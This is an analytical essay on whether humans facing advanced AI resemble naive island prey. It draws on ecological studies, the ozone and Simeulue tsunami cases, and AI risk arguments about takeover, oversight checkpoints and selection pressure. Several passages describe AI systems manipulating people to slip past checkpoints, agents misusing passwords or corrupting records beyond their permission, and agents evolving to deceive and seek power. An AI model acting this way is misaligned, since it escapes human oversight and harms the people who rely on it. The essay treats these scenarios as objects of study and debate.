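# Foresight and authorship: are humans facing AI like prey that has never met a predator?

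## Naive prey and the claim that humans are different

Prey naivety is the failure of a prey animal to recognise a predator, or to respond to it effectively, when the two species share no evolutionary history. Ecologists use it to explain why a predator introduced by people can wipe out an area's native animals within a few decades. *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (Carthey and Banks, 2014) describes it as the general explanation for such losses. *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* reports that the vast majority of recent bird and mammal extinctions occurred on islands, and suggests that naivety may account for some of them.

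Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (roughly, systems that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work) think humans may be as slow to see the danger as the island birds were, because they have never met anything like it. The obvious objection is that humans, unlike the birds, can anticipate a threat and tell each other about it, and are building the AI themselves. The question is how much these differences protect them.

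Wandering albatross chicks on the Kerguelen archipelago, in the southern Indian Ocean, are a small, recent example of naive prey. People brought cats to the archipelago in the 1950s. Albatross parents raise one chick at a time and, after brooding it for about a month, leave it alone for days while they forage. Researchers first documented cats killing chicks in 2014, after monitoring the birds for many years. Cotton, Barbraud and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and behavioural responses of wandering albatross chicks*, set cameras at the nests to take a photograph every two minutes. They compared how chicks reacted to cats and to southern giant petrels, large scavenging seabirds that evolved alongside the albatrosses. Chicks reared up in a defensive posture in 36% of encounters with a petrel but only 16% of encounters with a cat, even though cats killed eight chicks in that colony that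 year and petrels killed two.

The hormone samples show the same pattern. When researchers handled the chicks, the stress hormone corticosterone rose faster in those whose nests drew more petrels. The number of cats around a nest made no detectable difference. The samples are small (27 chicks for the hormones, 38 nests for the behaviour), and a giant petrel stands much taller than a cat, which alone might explain why chicks rear up more at petrels than at cats. Cotton and colleagues still think the most likely explanation is that the chicks barely perceive cats as a threat.

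### Levels of naivety

Banks and Dickman (2007), in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*, proposed a ranking of the ways prey can fail against an unfamiliar predator, which Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, set out as follows. At level 1 the prey does not recognise the predator, so it makes no defensive response, as when a chick ignores a cat. At level 2 it recognises the predator but responds in the wrong way, such as by freezing in front of an animal that hunts by scent. At level 3 it responds correctly but still dies, for example because the predator is faster.

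The Kerguelen chicks are mostly at level 1. Cotton and colleagues counted only photographs in which the chick was looking at the predator, so the chicks had seen the cat, but they had no sense that a cat is dangerous. The marine iguanas of the Galápagos are a good example of level 3. On islands with feral cats or dogs, they flee sooner from an approaching human than iguanas elsewhere do, but still too late to escape a simulated attack.

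Carthey and Blumstein also list a fourth level, which they credit to Carthey and Banks, in which prey over-respond. For example, they hide for longer than they need to and lose feeding time, so the predator seriously harms them without catching them. Carthey and Banks make two further points that matter for the comparison with AI. They say prey are more naive the more a predator differs from those they already know in appearance, behaviour and use of habitat. They also say some defences may work even when prey don't recognise the predator at all, as when a shell protects an animal from an enemy it has never seen before.

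Prey must recognise a predator before they can choose a defence, but recognition alone is not enough to protect them. Carthey and Blumstein stress this because many experiments in the field measure only whether prey can tell a predator's smell or shape from a harmless one. A species that can tell the difference may still be on its way to extinction.

### The comparison as an argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the comparison with AI runs like this:

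1. Prey that share no history with a predator often fail to recognise it or to respond effectively, and some such populations collapse.
2. They fail because they lack relevant experience, whether inherited or learned.
3. Humans have no experience of AI systems as capable as themselves, or more so.
4. Some such systems may do humans serious harm.
5. Humans have no substitute for the missing experience that is good enough to produce recognition and an effective response in time.
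6. Therefore humans are liable to fail to recognise dangerous AI, or to respond to it effectively, before the harm is done.

Premise 2 has decent support. Bandicoots, which are small marsupials, come close to a natural experiment because similar animals have different histories with dingoes. On the Australian mainland, they have lived with dingoes for thousands of years and avoid domestic dogs. Tasmania never had dingoes, and *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that residents there were as likely to see bandicoots or their droppings in yards with dogs as in yards without, some 200 years after dogs arrived.

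Ecology provides no support for premise 4. Cats eat albatross chicks because cats evolved to hunt, and that is no evidence about what an AI system will do. Anyone who uses the comparison has to establish the danger by other means. The comparison can still give a reason to doubt that humans would handle such a danger well if it existed. People tend to leave the remaining premise, premise 5, unstated, and those who raise the objection about human foresight deny it.

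The six steps are not an established argument in the literature. The premises above, and the use of the levels of naivety to sort human failures, are a reconstruction of what the comparison would need to be convincing. At least one published list of precedents for an AI takeover includes invasive species on islands, among them Guam's brown tree snake, but it cites them because the newcomers had a local advantage and bred fast, not because the prey were naive.

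Critics also object more generally that people who argue for AI risk pick the comparisons that suit them. For example, they ask why a writer likens training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that may one day maul its keeper, rather than to raising a golden retriever. They accept that an analogy may explain an idea or show that something is possible, but argue that it provides little evidence of what is likely unless someone first gathers all the comparable cases and counts them. Defenders reply that nobody has data on systems that do not exist yet, and that the "straightforward extrapolation" the critics prefer also relies on intuition.

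The complaint is partly justified here. *Predator-prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (2010) notes that not all prey respond badly to a predator with which they share no history. Ecologists who pooled studies of such prey from around the world found that the prey were naive overall in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Island birds are therefore a selected example of a bad outcome. They can show how a mechanism works, but not how likely the same thing is to happen to humans.

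### How this differs from the gorilla problem

The better-known animal comparison is the gorilla problem, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). The gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. A Cato Institute review of the book quotes Russell's definition of the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence.

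That argument depends on a gap in intelligence, but prey can be naive about a predator that is no smarter than they are. For example, house mice that people introduced to Gough Island in the South Atlantic and Marion Island in the southern Indian Ocean attack albatrosses many times their size. *Killing behaviors in rodents* describes a study on Marion that found 13 adult wandering albatrosses with mouse bites on the scalp and wing joints, of which 23% died. On Gough, mice killed so many seabird chicks that *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation* calls the losses "demographically unsustainable". The birds may not see a mouse as a threat, or they may see the threat but have no useful defence. Neither explanation requires the mice to be smarter than the birds.

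The two arguments therefore fail under different conditions. If AI never becomes more intelligent than humans, the gorilla problem goes away, but the worry about naivety remains for any unfamiliar system that can do damage. Perfect recognition of the danger would remove the worry about naivety but not the gorilla problem, because a gorilla that understood exactly how dangerous humans are would be no better able to stop them. That gorilla would be at level 3 of the ranking. People who switch between the two comparisons without noticing can end up answering one with a reply that works only against the other.

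### Three differences between humans and prey

The objection to the comparison combines three claims about humans, which need to be assessed separately because each can be true while the others are false.

Foresight here means forming a correct expectation of a harm before suffering it. An albatross chick cannot do this about a cat, but people have formed expectations about AI. The economist Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times in 2024, recalled that some of the most influential figures in the technology sector had signed a letter in May 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Their expectation counts as foresight only if it is correct, and the signatures are not evidence enough to settle that. Russell thinks the expectation has had little effect. In a 2013 talk he asked his audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a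 message saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the anticipated arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

Humans also pass on warnings. The Kerguelen chicks lack such warnings. Many of the chicks that cats attack die at once or within days, so few survive to learn from the experience. Most attacks happen while the parents are away, so the parents have nothing to teach them either. Among humans, harm to one person can be enough to warn others, provided that someone records what happened and others believe it. This does not require foresight, because the warning can come after the first harm.

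Humans design AI, train it and decide where to use it, whereas prey has no part in making its predator. Campanella draws two conclusions from this. He writes that if a machine outsmarts humans, it will be "not by accident, but by design", and that AI's future is "in our hands" because even the most advanced AI will be a product of human ingenuity. Russell makes the point more cautiously, describing AI, unlike aliens, as something "over which we have some say". Authorship bears on premise 3 as well as premise 5, because the people who build a system have usually worked with its predecessors, so it is not completely unfamiliar to them.

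### When a difference defeats the comparison

Any two cases differ in countless ways, so pointing out a difference is never enough. Albatrosses have feathers and humans do not, and AI systems do not eat people, but neither fact matters here. A difference defeats an argument from analogy only if it bears on what caused the outcome in the original case. It must remove the cause of the chicks' deaths from the human case, or weaken that cause so much that the outcome no longer follows. There must also be no other remaining cause that would produce the same outcome.

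Critics often accuse people who fear AI of dismissing every reassuring precedent by saying "AI is different". Saying "humans are different" dismisses an alarming precedent in the same way, and it is no more convincing until someone explains what the difference changes.

How much foresight helps depends on the level of naivety. At level 1, an animal fails because nothing in its past marks the newcomer as dangerous. Someone who correctly expects an AI system to attempt a certain kind of harm is not naive in this way, even if they have never suffered that harm, so the objection succeeds at this level. Many of the most striking stories about naive animals are level 1 stories, and they are misleading when applied to people who have discussed a danger for years.

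At level 2, the failure comes from not knowing what works. Suppose a company expects that one of its AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) might misuse a password, so it instructs the agent not to. The company has recognised the danger, but if the instruction has no reliable effect, the company is like an animal that freezes in front of a predator that hunts by scent. People can correctly expect a harm for a long time without knowing how to prevent it.

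The objection is weaker at level 3, where the cause is the relative strength of the two sides. An accurate forecast doesn't close a gap in ability by itself, though foresight can help indirectly by giving people time to prepare or persuading them not to let the stronger party in at all. Authorship is the only listed human difference that might address level 3 directly, since the makers of a system might be able to limit how strong it becomes, depending on how much control they have. Foresight can make level 4 more likely, because people who expect a danger may give up a lot to avoid one that was smaller than they thought.

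### Recognition lag and response window

So foresight makes humans different from naive prey only if it leads them to recognize the threat and act early enough. This suggests a quantitative test.

Call the recognition lag *L*. It is the time from the first harm, or the first sign of it, until those able to act accept its cause. The last part of the definition matters. A junior engineer who guesses right on the first day has not ended the lag if nobody with authority believes her. Call the response window *W*: the time from that same first harm or sign until people can no longer prevent or reverse the loss. And let *A* be the time that effective action takes once they have accepted the cause. Foresight protects only if

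$$L + A < W.$$

In an invented example, a firm's AI agents begin to corrupt its payment records. The system overwrites the last clean backup 60 days later, after which nobody can restore the records, so *W* is 60 days. Staff notice odd entries on day 10 but blame a clerk, and managers don't accept that the agents are responsible until day 40. Locking the agents out and restoring the data would take another 30 days. The firm would therefore need 70 days in total, which is longer than *W*, so it loses its records.

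If the firm had expected this kind of fault, its managers would suspect the agents as soon as the odd entries turned up on day 10. The total would fall to 40 days and the records would survive. But if the backup lasted only 25 days, the firm would fail even if it recognised the cause on the first day, because the repair alone takes 30. A shorter *A* could save it. If the firm had rehearsed the repair and cut it to 12 days, recognising the cause on day 10 would leave three days to spare. Foresight is therefore worth more when it leads people to prepare as well as to recognise the problem sooner.

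The levels of naivety fit the inequality fairly naturally. Level 1 naivety makes *L* long. Level 2 adds to *A*, since people lose time on remedies that do not work. At level 3 no available action is effective, so *A* has no finite value and the speed of recognition stops mattering. The test does not apply only when a defence works without recognition, like the shell. The human counterpart would be a standing precaution, such as denying all agents access to the payment system, whether or not anyone suspects them.

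The quantities are harder to measure in real cases than in the invented one. *W* often becomes known only after it has closed, and people may disagree about when to start counting. Kerguelen has both difficulties. People recognised the problem quickly if cats began to kill albatross chicks shortly before 2014, but took half a century if the killing began soon after the 1950s. Cotton and colleagues favour the later date, because researchers had watched the birds for so long without seeing an attack. The window at least seems to have been long. In earlier modelling that they cite, the albatross population shrinks by 2.7% to 4.5% a year without cat control. At that rate it would halve in roughly 15 to 25 years. In 2022 researchers killed 30 cats in two zones of the colony, and afterwards counted 0.02 and 0.04 cats per kilometre there, compared with 0.14 and 0.18 in the two zones they had left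 alone.

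## The case that foresight and shared warnings protect humans

People can sometimes work out how something will cause harm before it hurts anyone, and then make rules that protect even those who never hear the warning or don't believe it. If they can do this reliably enough, premise 5 of the comparison with prey is false, because humans have a substitute for the missing experience.

AI looks like a good example, since people warned about intelligent machines decades before anyone could build them. In 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control".

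In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

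No albatross has given a warning like Turing's or Good's. The two warnings show that people can imagine a danger nobody has met, but not that imagining it protects them. We can't yet tell from AI whether it does, because the harm that Turing and Good had in mind has not happened. A hazard that people predicted, then met, then dealt with is better evidence.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a prediction about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which is why they seemed so safe. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would therefore survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

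$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom that starts the cycle comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland had therefore identified a serious danger from a product that had shown no sign of being harmful.

British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and went on to phase out CFCs under the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives recovery dates from the 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer, the latest published in full. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level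 by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

Recent measurements match that forecast. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September, the Antarctic was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. One mild year is weak evidence, because stratospheric weather affects the size of the hole. The stronger evidence is that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

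This is about as strong an example as one could find to support the objection. People made the hazard, nobody had met anything like it, two scientists predicted it from its mechanism, and nearly every step of the response worked. It also shows that a prediction can shorten the recognition lag. When scientists found the hole in 1985, they already suspected a cause, much as the managers in the invented payments example would have suspected their AI agents on day 10.

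Still, foresight was only part of what led to the treaty, which came thirteen years after the prediction. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 because of the theory, but governments agreed on binding worldwide cuts only after they had seen the damage. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but their chemistry implied a gradual thinning around the world. Instead, a hole formed over Antarctica faster than they had predicted, because of further reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles that nobody had included in the calculations.

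People had decades to respond, so there was time to correct the error. A treaty could also deal with the cause fairly easily, because a small number of companies made CFCs and chemists could find replacements. Climate change lacks those advantages. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. Annual emissions have risen greatly since then, even though that early forecast included a mechanism and a number. The ozone case proves that foresight can protect people from a new hazard of their own making, but presenting it as typical is as selective as using only island birds as examples.

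### The story on Simeulue

Shared warnings can work much faster than treaties. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed nearly a quarter of a million people. The earthquake that caused it began close to Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the west coast of Sumatra. On Simeulue, that tsunami and another in March 2005 together killed seven people, according to *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006).

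The islanders had a story about a tsunami, or *smong* in their language, that killed hundreds of people there in 1907. According to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives*, the story taught people to run to higher ground as fast as they could if the ground shook violently and the sea drew back. One survivor, Riswan, told The World for *Some people on Indonesia’s Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024) that when he felt the earthquake, he immediately remembered what his parents had told him and got his family out.

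The village of Langi, at the island's northern end, is the most impressive case. It had no electricity grid and no official warning system, and the first waves, more than 10 metres high, arrived less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. A member of the team that went there afterwards reports that the waves demolished the village and that everyone in it survived (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2024). In the terms of the earlier test, *W* was under ten minutes. The islanders escaped in that time because they already knew from the story what the shaking meant and what to do, so *L* was close to zero and *A* was the time it takes to run up a hill.

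The evidence that the *smong* story saved the islanders comes from wave measurements, survivors' accounts and the contrast with the coast of Sumatra, where the same researchers had seen far more death. *What's in a name?*, a later study of the tradition, also attributes the islanders' survival to the story. Nobody could test this with a controlled experiment. High ground near the villages must have helped too, but it could only help people who knew to run there. In the more populous south, the waves averaged only 3 metres, which probably also kept the toll down, although they still destroyed whole villages. Weak waves can't explain the survival at Langi, however.

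Estimates of the island's death toll differ, but all are low for its population. The Redwood Coast team gives seven deaths among more than 75,000 people, or roughly one in 11,000. UN Indonesia gives six among 100,000. A higher official figure of 44 may include people who died in the separate earthquake of March 2005.

Simeulue is a case of shared warning without foresight. The islanders had no story to warn them of the 1907 tsunami, and later generations had one only because people died in it. Humans could learn about AI in the same way only if the first disaster left enough survivors, and enough time before the next one, for the lesson to spread.

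The story also tied a sign that anyone could notice to an action that anyone could take, which most warnings about AI don't do. Over the years the islanders had merged two events into one, but the error did no harm because the sign and the action were still right. Turing's lecture was more sophisticated, but even a listener who believed all of it would not have learned what sign to watch for or what to do.

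### Would visible checkpoints give warning in time?

Some AI researchers think there will be warning signs and that they will be hard to miss. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, argues that an AI system could not drive humans extinct without first passing several "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in. The essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible. It then goes through the ways one species has caused another's extinction: competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the environment.

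The essay argues that an AI system could come to compete with humans for resources only if it no longer needed people. At present people mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and try to keep humans alive, because it would need them as much as people need oxygen-producing plants. It would have no reason to get rid of them until machines had taken over the entire chain of production, and every major step towards that would be visible. The essay also argues that these steps would take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

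AI cannot physically hunt people either, unless someone gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments that started to build such weapons systems would alert people to the danger. AI's energy use could do great environmental damage only if people kept building data centres for it. Richards and colleagues conclude that people "will know in advance" when extinction by AI is becoming a credible concern. Until then, they want governments and researchers to concentrate on harms that already exist, such as surveillance and manipulation.

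The argument is a good reason to doubt that a clever enough program could wipe out humanity from a server without anyone seeing it coming, because factories, mines and power stations are large and slow to build. But it is about extinction, and premise 4 of the comparison with prey is only that AI may do serious harm. Richards and colleagues themselves say that AI could accidentally kill many people, "potentially even millions", and that flawed systems of modest intelligence are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. Harm on that scale could therefore happen without an automated economy. The unauthorised acts by AI agents in 2026, which a later section covers, also happened without one.

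An AI system's dependence on humans is a weaker safeguard than it looks. People depend on plants for oxygen and have still cleared forests and driven plant species to extinction. A system that needed humans to run power stations would have a reason to keep the stations running, which is a much narrower aim than keeping everybody safe. The argument also applies only if the system cares about its own long-term survival. A badly designed system pursuing a short-term target might do enormous damage without considering who would repair its chips the following year.

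Richards and colleagues recognize that a superintelligent system might get around the checkpoints by manipulating people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They propose training people and developing tools to resist manipulation by today's systems, as companies already do against phishing. That seems sensible and might work up to a point. But if people can be talked into these steps, passing a checkpoint would look like an ordinary decision by a government or company with its own reasons, and nobody watching would see a sign of danger.

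Even without manipulation, a checkpoint protects people only if someone stops there. Companies would automate mining, then shipping, then chip-making. Each step would probably make money, and none would be the obvious place to stop. Visible steps can shorten *L* but not *A*, which may grow as an economy comes to rely on the systems that someone would have to switch off.

The essay also says that planning around distant forecasts is impractical because the unknowns grow so fast as forecasters look further ahead. But its reassurance depends on the same kind of forecast, that robotics will stay slow and full automation will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. If that forecast is wrong, the checkpoints could pass faster than governments can respond.

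### What moose, monkeys and blackbirds can learn

The objection also depends on animals being much worse than humans at learning about danger, but the difference is smaller than people tend to assume. Moose around Yellowstone National Park lived for about 50 years without wolves or grizzly bears, until both returned. In *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) compared moose there and in Scandinavia, where brown bears had come back, with moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left.

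Berger's team exposed the moose to signs of predators, including recorded wolf howls and the smell of wolves and bears, with human urine as a control for the smells. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Moose, ravens and memories of sharp teeth*, they played the howls, as well as lion roars and dummy noises, on a car stereo with a marine battery and speakers. Berger sometimes approached the animals in a moose suit. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001) reports that moose in places without predators were six times less likely than Alaskan moose to recognise the cues. In Scandinavia, the returning bears killed adult moose at disproportionately high rates.

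The mothers learned quickly, though. Those that lost calves in the Jackson Hole area, south of Yellowstone, became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Berger thought moose that had lost even one calf might become as wary as Alaskan moose within a generation, and that fears of imminent extinction might be unwarranted.

Swedish moose seem to respond similarly to human hunters. *Naivety dies with the calf* (Graf, Thurfjell and colleagues, 2024) tracked 51 females with GPS collars and compared those that had lost a calf in the previous hunting season with those that had not. Mothers that had lost a calf stayed closer to forest and further from houses. They also went nearer to roads, but at night, when nobody hunts. The researchers are right to call this only potential learning, because they compared different mothers, and the two groups may have differed already.

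Yellowstone's moose mothers had two advantages over the albatross chicks on Kerguelen. Wolves had hunted their ancestors for thousands of years, so the mothers may have been recovering an old response rather than acquiring a new one. They also lived to learn from the attacks that killed their calves, whereas a chick killed by a cat has no chance to learn. People who expect humans to learn about AI from its mistakes are assuming that humans will survive those mistakes, as the mothers survived the attacks.

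Learning what a wolf is did not make moose calves safe, either. In Alaska's Susitna River drainage, where moose still live with wolves and grizzlies, only four in ten calves reached their first birthday. At the Wyoming site with the lowest survival, nine in ten did.

Moose mostly learn alone, but some animals learn fear from each other. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* includes the abstract of a 1980 experiment in which Susan Mineka and colleagues placed food on the far side of a snake and watched how 20 rhesus monkeys reacted. Most of the ten raised in the wild were frightened and reluctant to reach for the food, while most of the ten raised in a laboratory reacted only mildly. This suggests that monkeys have to learn to fear snakes.

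Monkeys can learn to fear something by watching other monkeys react to it. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the animals seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Other monkeys watched one type of tape over 12 sessions. Those that saw the snake or the crocodile became afraid of it, but those that saw the flowers or the rabbit did not, even though the monkeys on the tapes looked just as scared. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* describes earlier work by Mineka's group in which monkeys that had learned to fear snakes this way were no less afraid three months later.

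Blackbirds are less choosy. In 1978 the biologist Eberhard Curio and two colleagues showed one blackbird an owl while a second blackbird, which could not see the owl, saw a harmless Australian honeyeater. The first bird mobbed the owl, and the second learned to treat the honeyeater as an enemy. The second bird then passed the false alarm to a third, and the researchers continued this along a chain of six. They also taught blackbirds to mob a plastic bottle.

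So animals can acquire a fear of something that has never hurt them, and pass it on. Humans do this far better because they have language and writing and don't need to be in the same place, but that is a difference of degree. Only humans seem to warn each other about dangers that nobody has experienced. The first blackbird in the chain had to see a real owl, whereas Molina and Rowland warned about damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed it.

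If humans share some of the monkeys' bias, they will take a warning about an animal with teeth more seriously, and spread it more easily, than one about a helpful program on a laptop. This is speculation, because the experiments used toys to test monkeys, not people. But the Kerguelen chicks reared up at a large, familiar bird and mostly ignored a cat, and it would be surprising if people were entirely free of the same tendency.

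### How long a warning lasts

Turing gave his lecture 75 years ago. People have to remember an early warning until they need it, and the history of floods suggests that this is difficult. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They picked seven extreme floods on the Vltava between 1118 and 1845. For each flood, they measured how high above the nearest stream or river people founded new settlements in the 25 years before it and in the generations after it.

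In the first 25 years after a flood, people built on higher ground than before. The second generation moved back down to about the pre-flood height, and the researchers found no further change in the third and fourth. A statistical model in which the height of settlements rose and then fell fitted the data better than one with a steady trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and they call the idea that knowledge of a distant event passes down the generations "a myth".

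The explanation is less certain than that conclusion suggests. The researchers mention some rival explanations. People needed water every day and faced a great flood perhaps once in several generations, so they may have remembered the danger and decided that the river was worth the risk. Safe land also ran short as the population grew. The rise in height after floods was larger outside the Vltava basin than inside it, which is odd if memories of floods on the Vltava caused it. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of these floods also struck other parts of central Europe. In a smaller set of 252 settlements, in valleys with mapped flood zones, they found no clear overall difference between the share built in the danger zone before floods and the share built there afterwards.

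Simeulue is a direct counterexample to the claim about a myth. The islanders acted on a story 97 years after the event, when almost nobody who remembered 1907 can have been alive. Their warning may have lasted because it was easy to follow. They only had to run up a hill after a violent earthquake, which takes an hour or so and is seldom necessary. People may ignore even a warning they remember well if following it means the daily inconvenience of living away from the river.

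Warnings about AI are closer to the kind that require sacrifice. A company might have to delay a product, or a government might have to give up an advantage over its rivals, to avoid a harm that may never come. Books and recordings will probably keep the warnings from being forgotten, but they may not make people heed them. Chronicles also recorded the Czech floods, and Fanta and colleagues think that the written record had no effect on where ordinary people built.

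Institutions can help by repeating the warning on a schedule. The parties to the Montreal Protocol get a new ozone assessment every four years, whether or not anyone is worried. The full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page from NOAA, the US agency that studies the oceans and the atmosphere. But the effort is hard to sustain, even under a treaty widely regarded as the most successful environmental agreement ever made. The ozone layer is still decades from recovering, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

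### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Foresight, as defined earlier, requires a correct expectation, so it matters how accurate AI forecasters are. Their recent record is mixed at best. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

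Forecasters may still be making the same kind of mistake. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. That spring, it asked the panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which was its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Nobody can check that forecast yet. Experts who underestimate progress on mathematics tests might still be right about whole occupations, because doing a job involves much that a test leaves out. But if they are underestimating progress in both, governments that plan around 2050 have less time than they think.

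Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over most programming and AI research during 2027. By November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was saying that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030.

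People who expect a capability too late will have prepared too little when it arrives. If they expect it too early, they may put a lot of effort into guarding against a danger that isn't there yet, as over-responding prey do, and may be ignored the next time they warn of one. Because the two errors do different damage, averaging them doesn't show that forecasters are about right.

A more basic weakness is that most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do and when, rather than a particular harm and the mechanism that would produce it. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, named the substance, the reaction and the damage, so other scientists could check each step and knew what to measure. Good proposed a mechanism for greater intelligence, machines designing better machines, but he left open what an ultraintelligent machine would then do.

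However, people may need an agreed response more than they need better dates. The islanders on Simeulue didn't know when the next tsunami would come, but this didn't matter because they had agreed on what to do when the ground shook. A developer could likewise decide in advance to shut an agent down the first time the agent uses a password that nobody gave it. That rule would work equally well in 2027 or 2050, if someone notices the password use and the developer keeps to its decision.

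## The case that humans are safer because they build AI

A developer can shut down an agent that misuses a password because the agent runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. Developers also decide whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on, which version to keep and where it runs. The birds on Kerguelen had no such control over the cats that arrived there, which already had their claws, appetite and way of hunting.

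In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe a bolder version of this argument, which they credit to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. According to this argument, humans crave dominance because natural selection gave them that drive. AI systems are not a product of natural selection, so there is no reason to expect them to have it.

If that is right, authorship might mean that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI system, whereas foresight and shared warnings only help people respond to a danger. Authorship therefore bears on premise 4 of the comparison, that some AI systems may do humans serious harm, as well as on the premises about experience.

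Because developers build AI systems, they can in principle choose a system's traits, test it before release, inspect its internals, correct or withdraw it, and cut off its electricity and hardware. Prey have none of these powers over their predators. But each power works only under certain conditions, and a developer might have some without the others.

### Choosing the traits

Unlike prey animals, people can breed a predator to be gentler, as they did with dogs. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development resembles this breeding more than evolution in the wild. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction, the test biologists use most often. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are now meek and obedient. Developers do something similar when they drop a version of a model that deceives users and build on one that doesn't. House cats are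 only half domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates, and the cats on Kerguelen have escaped human control altogether.

Building AI makes humans safer only if developers can produce the traits they want and if they want safe ones. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they will choose safe traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will evolve whether or not anyone intends it, because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit those differences. Evolution tends to make animals selfish, so Hendrycks expects it to do the same to AI. He thinks competition will lead companies and governments to pick whichever agents give them an edge, and he expects those agents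 to deceive people, seek power and have few moral scruples.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, so meeting them doesn't determine whether the result will be selfish or docile. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives, favours selfishness, whereas selection by people who can plan ahead favours whatever those people want. Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense, but his conclusion requires that selection to be blind.

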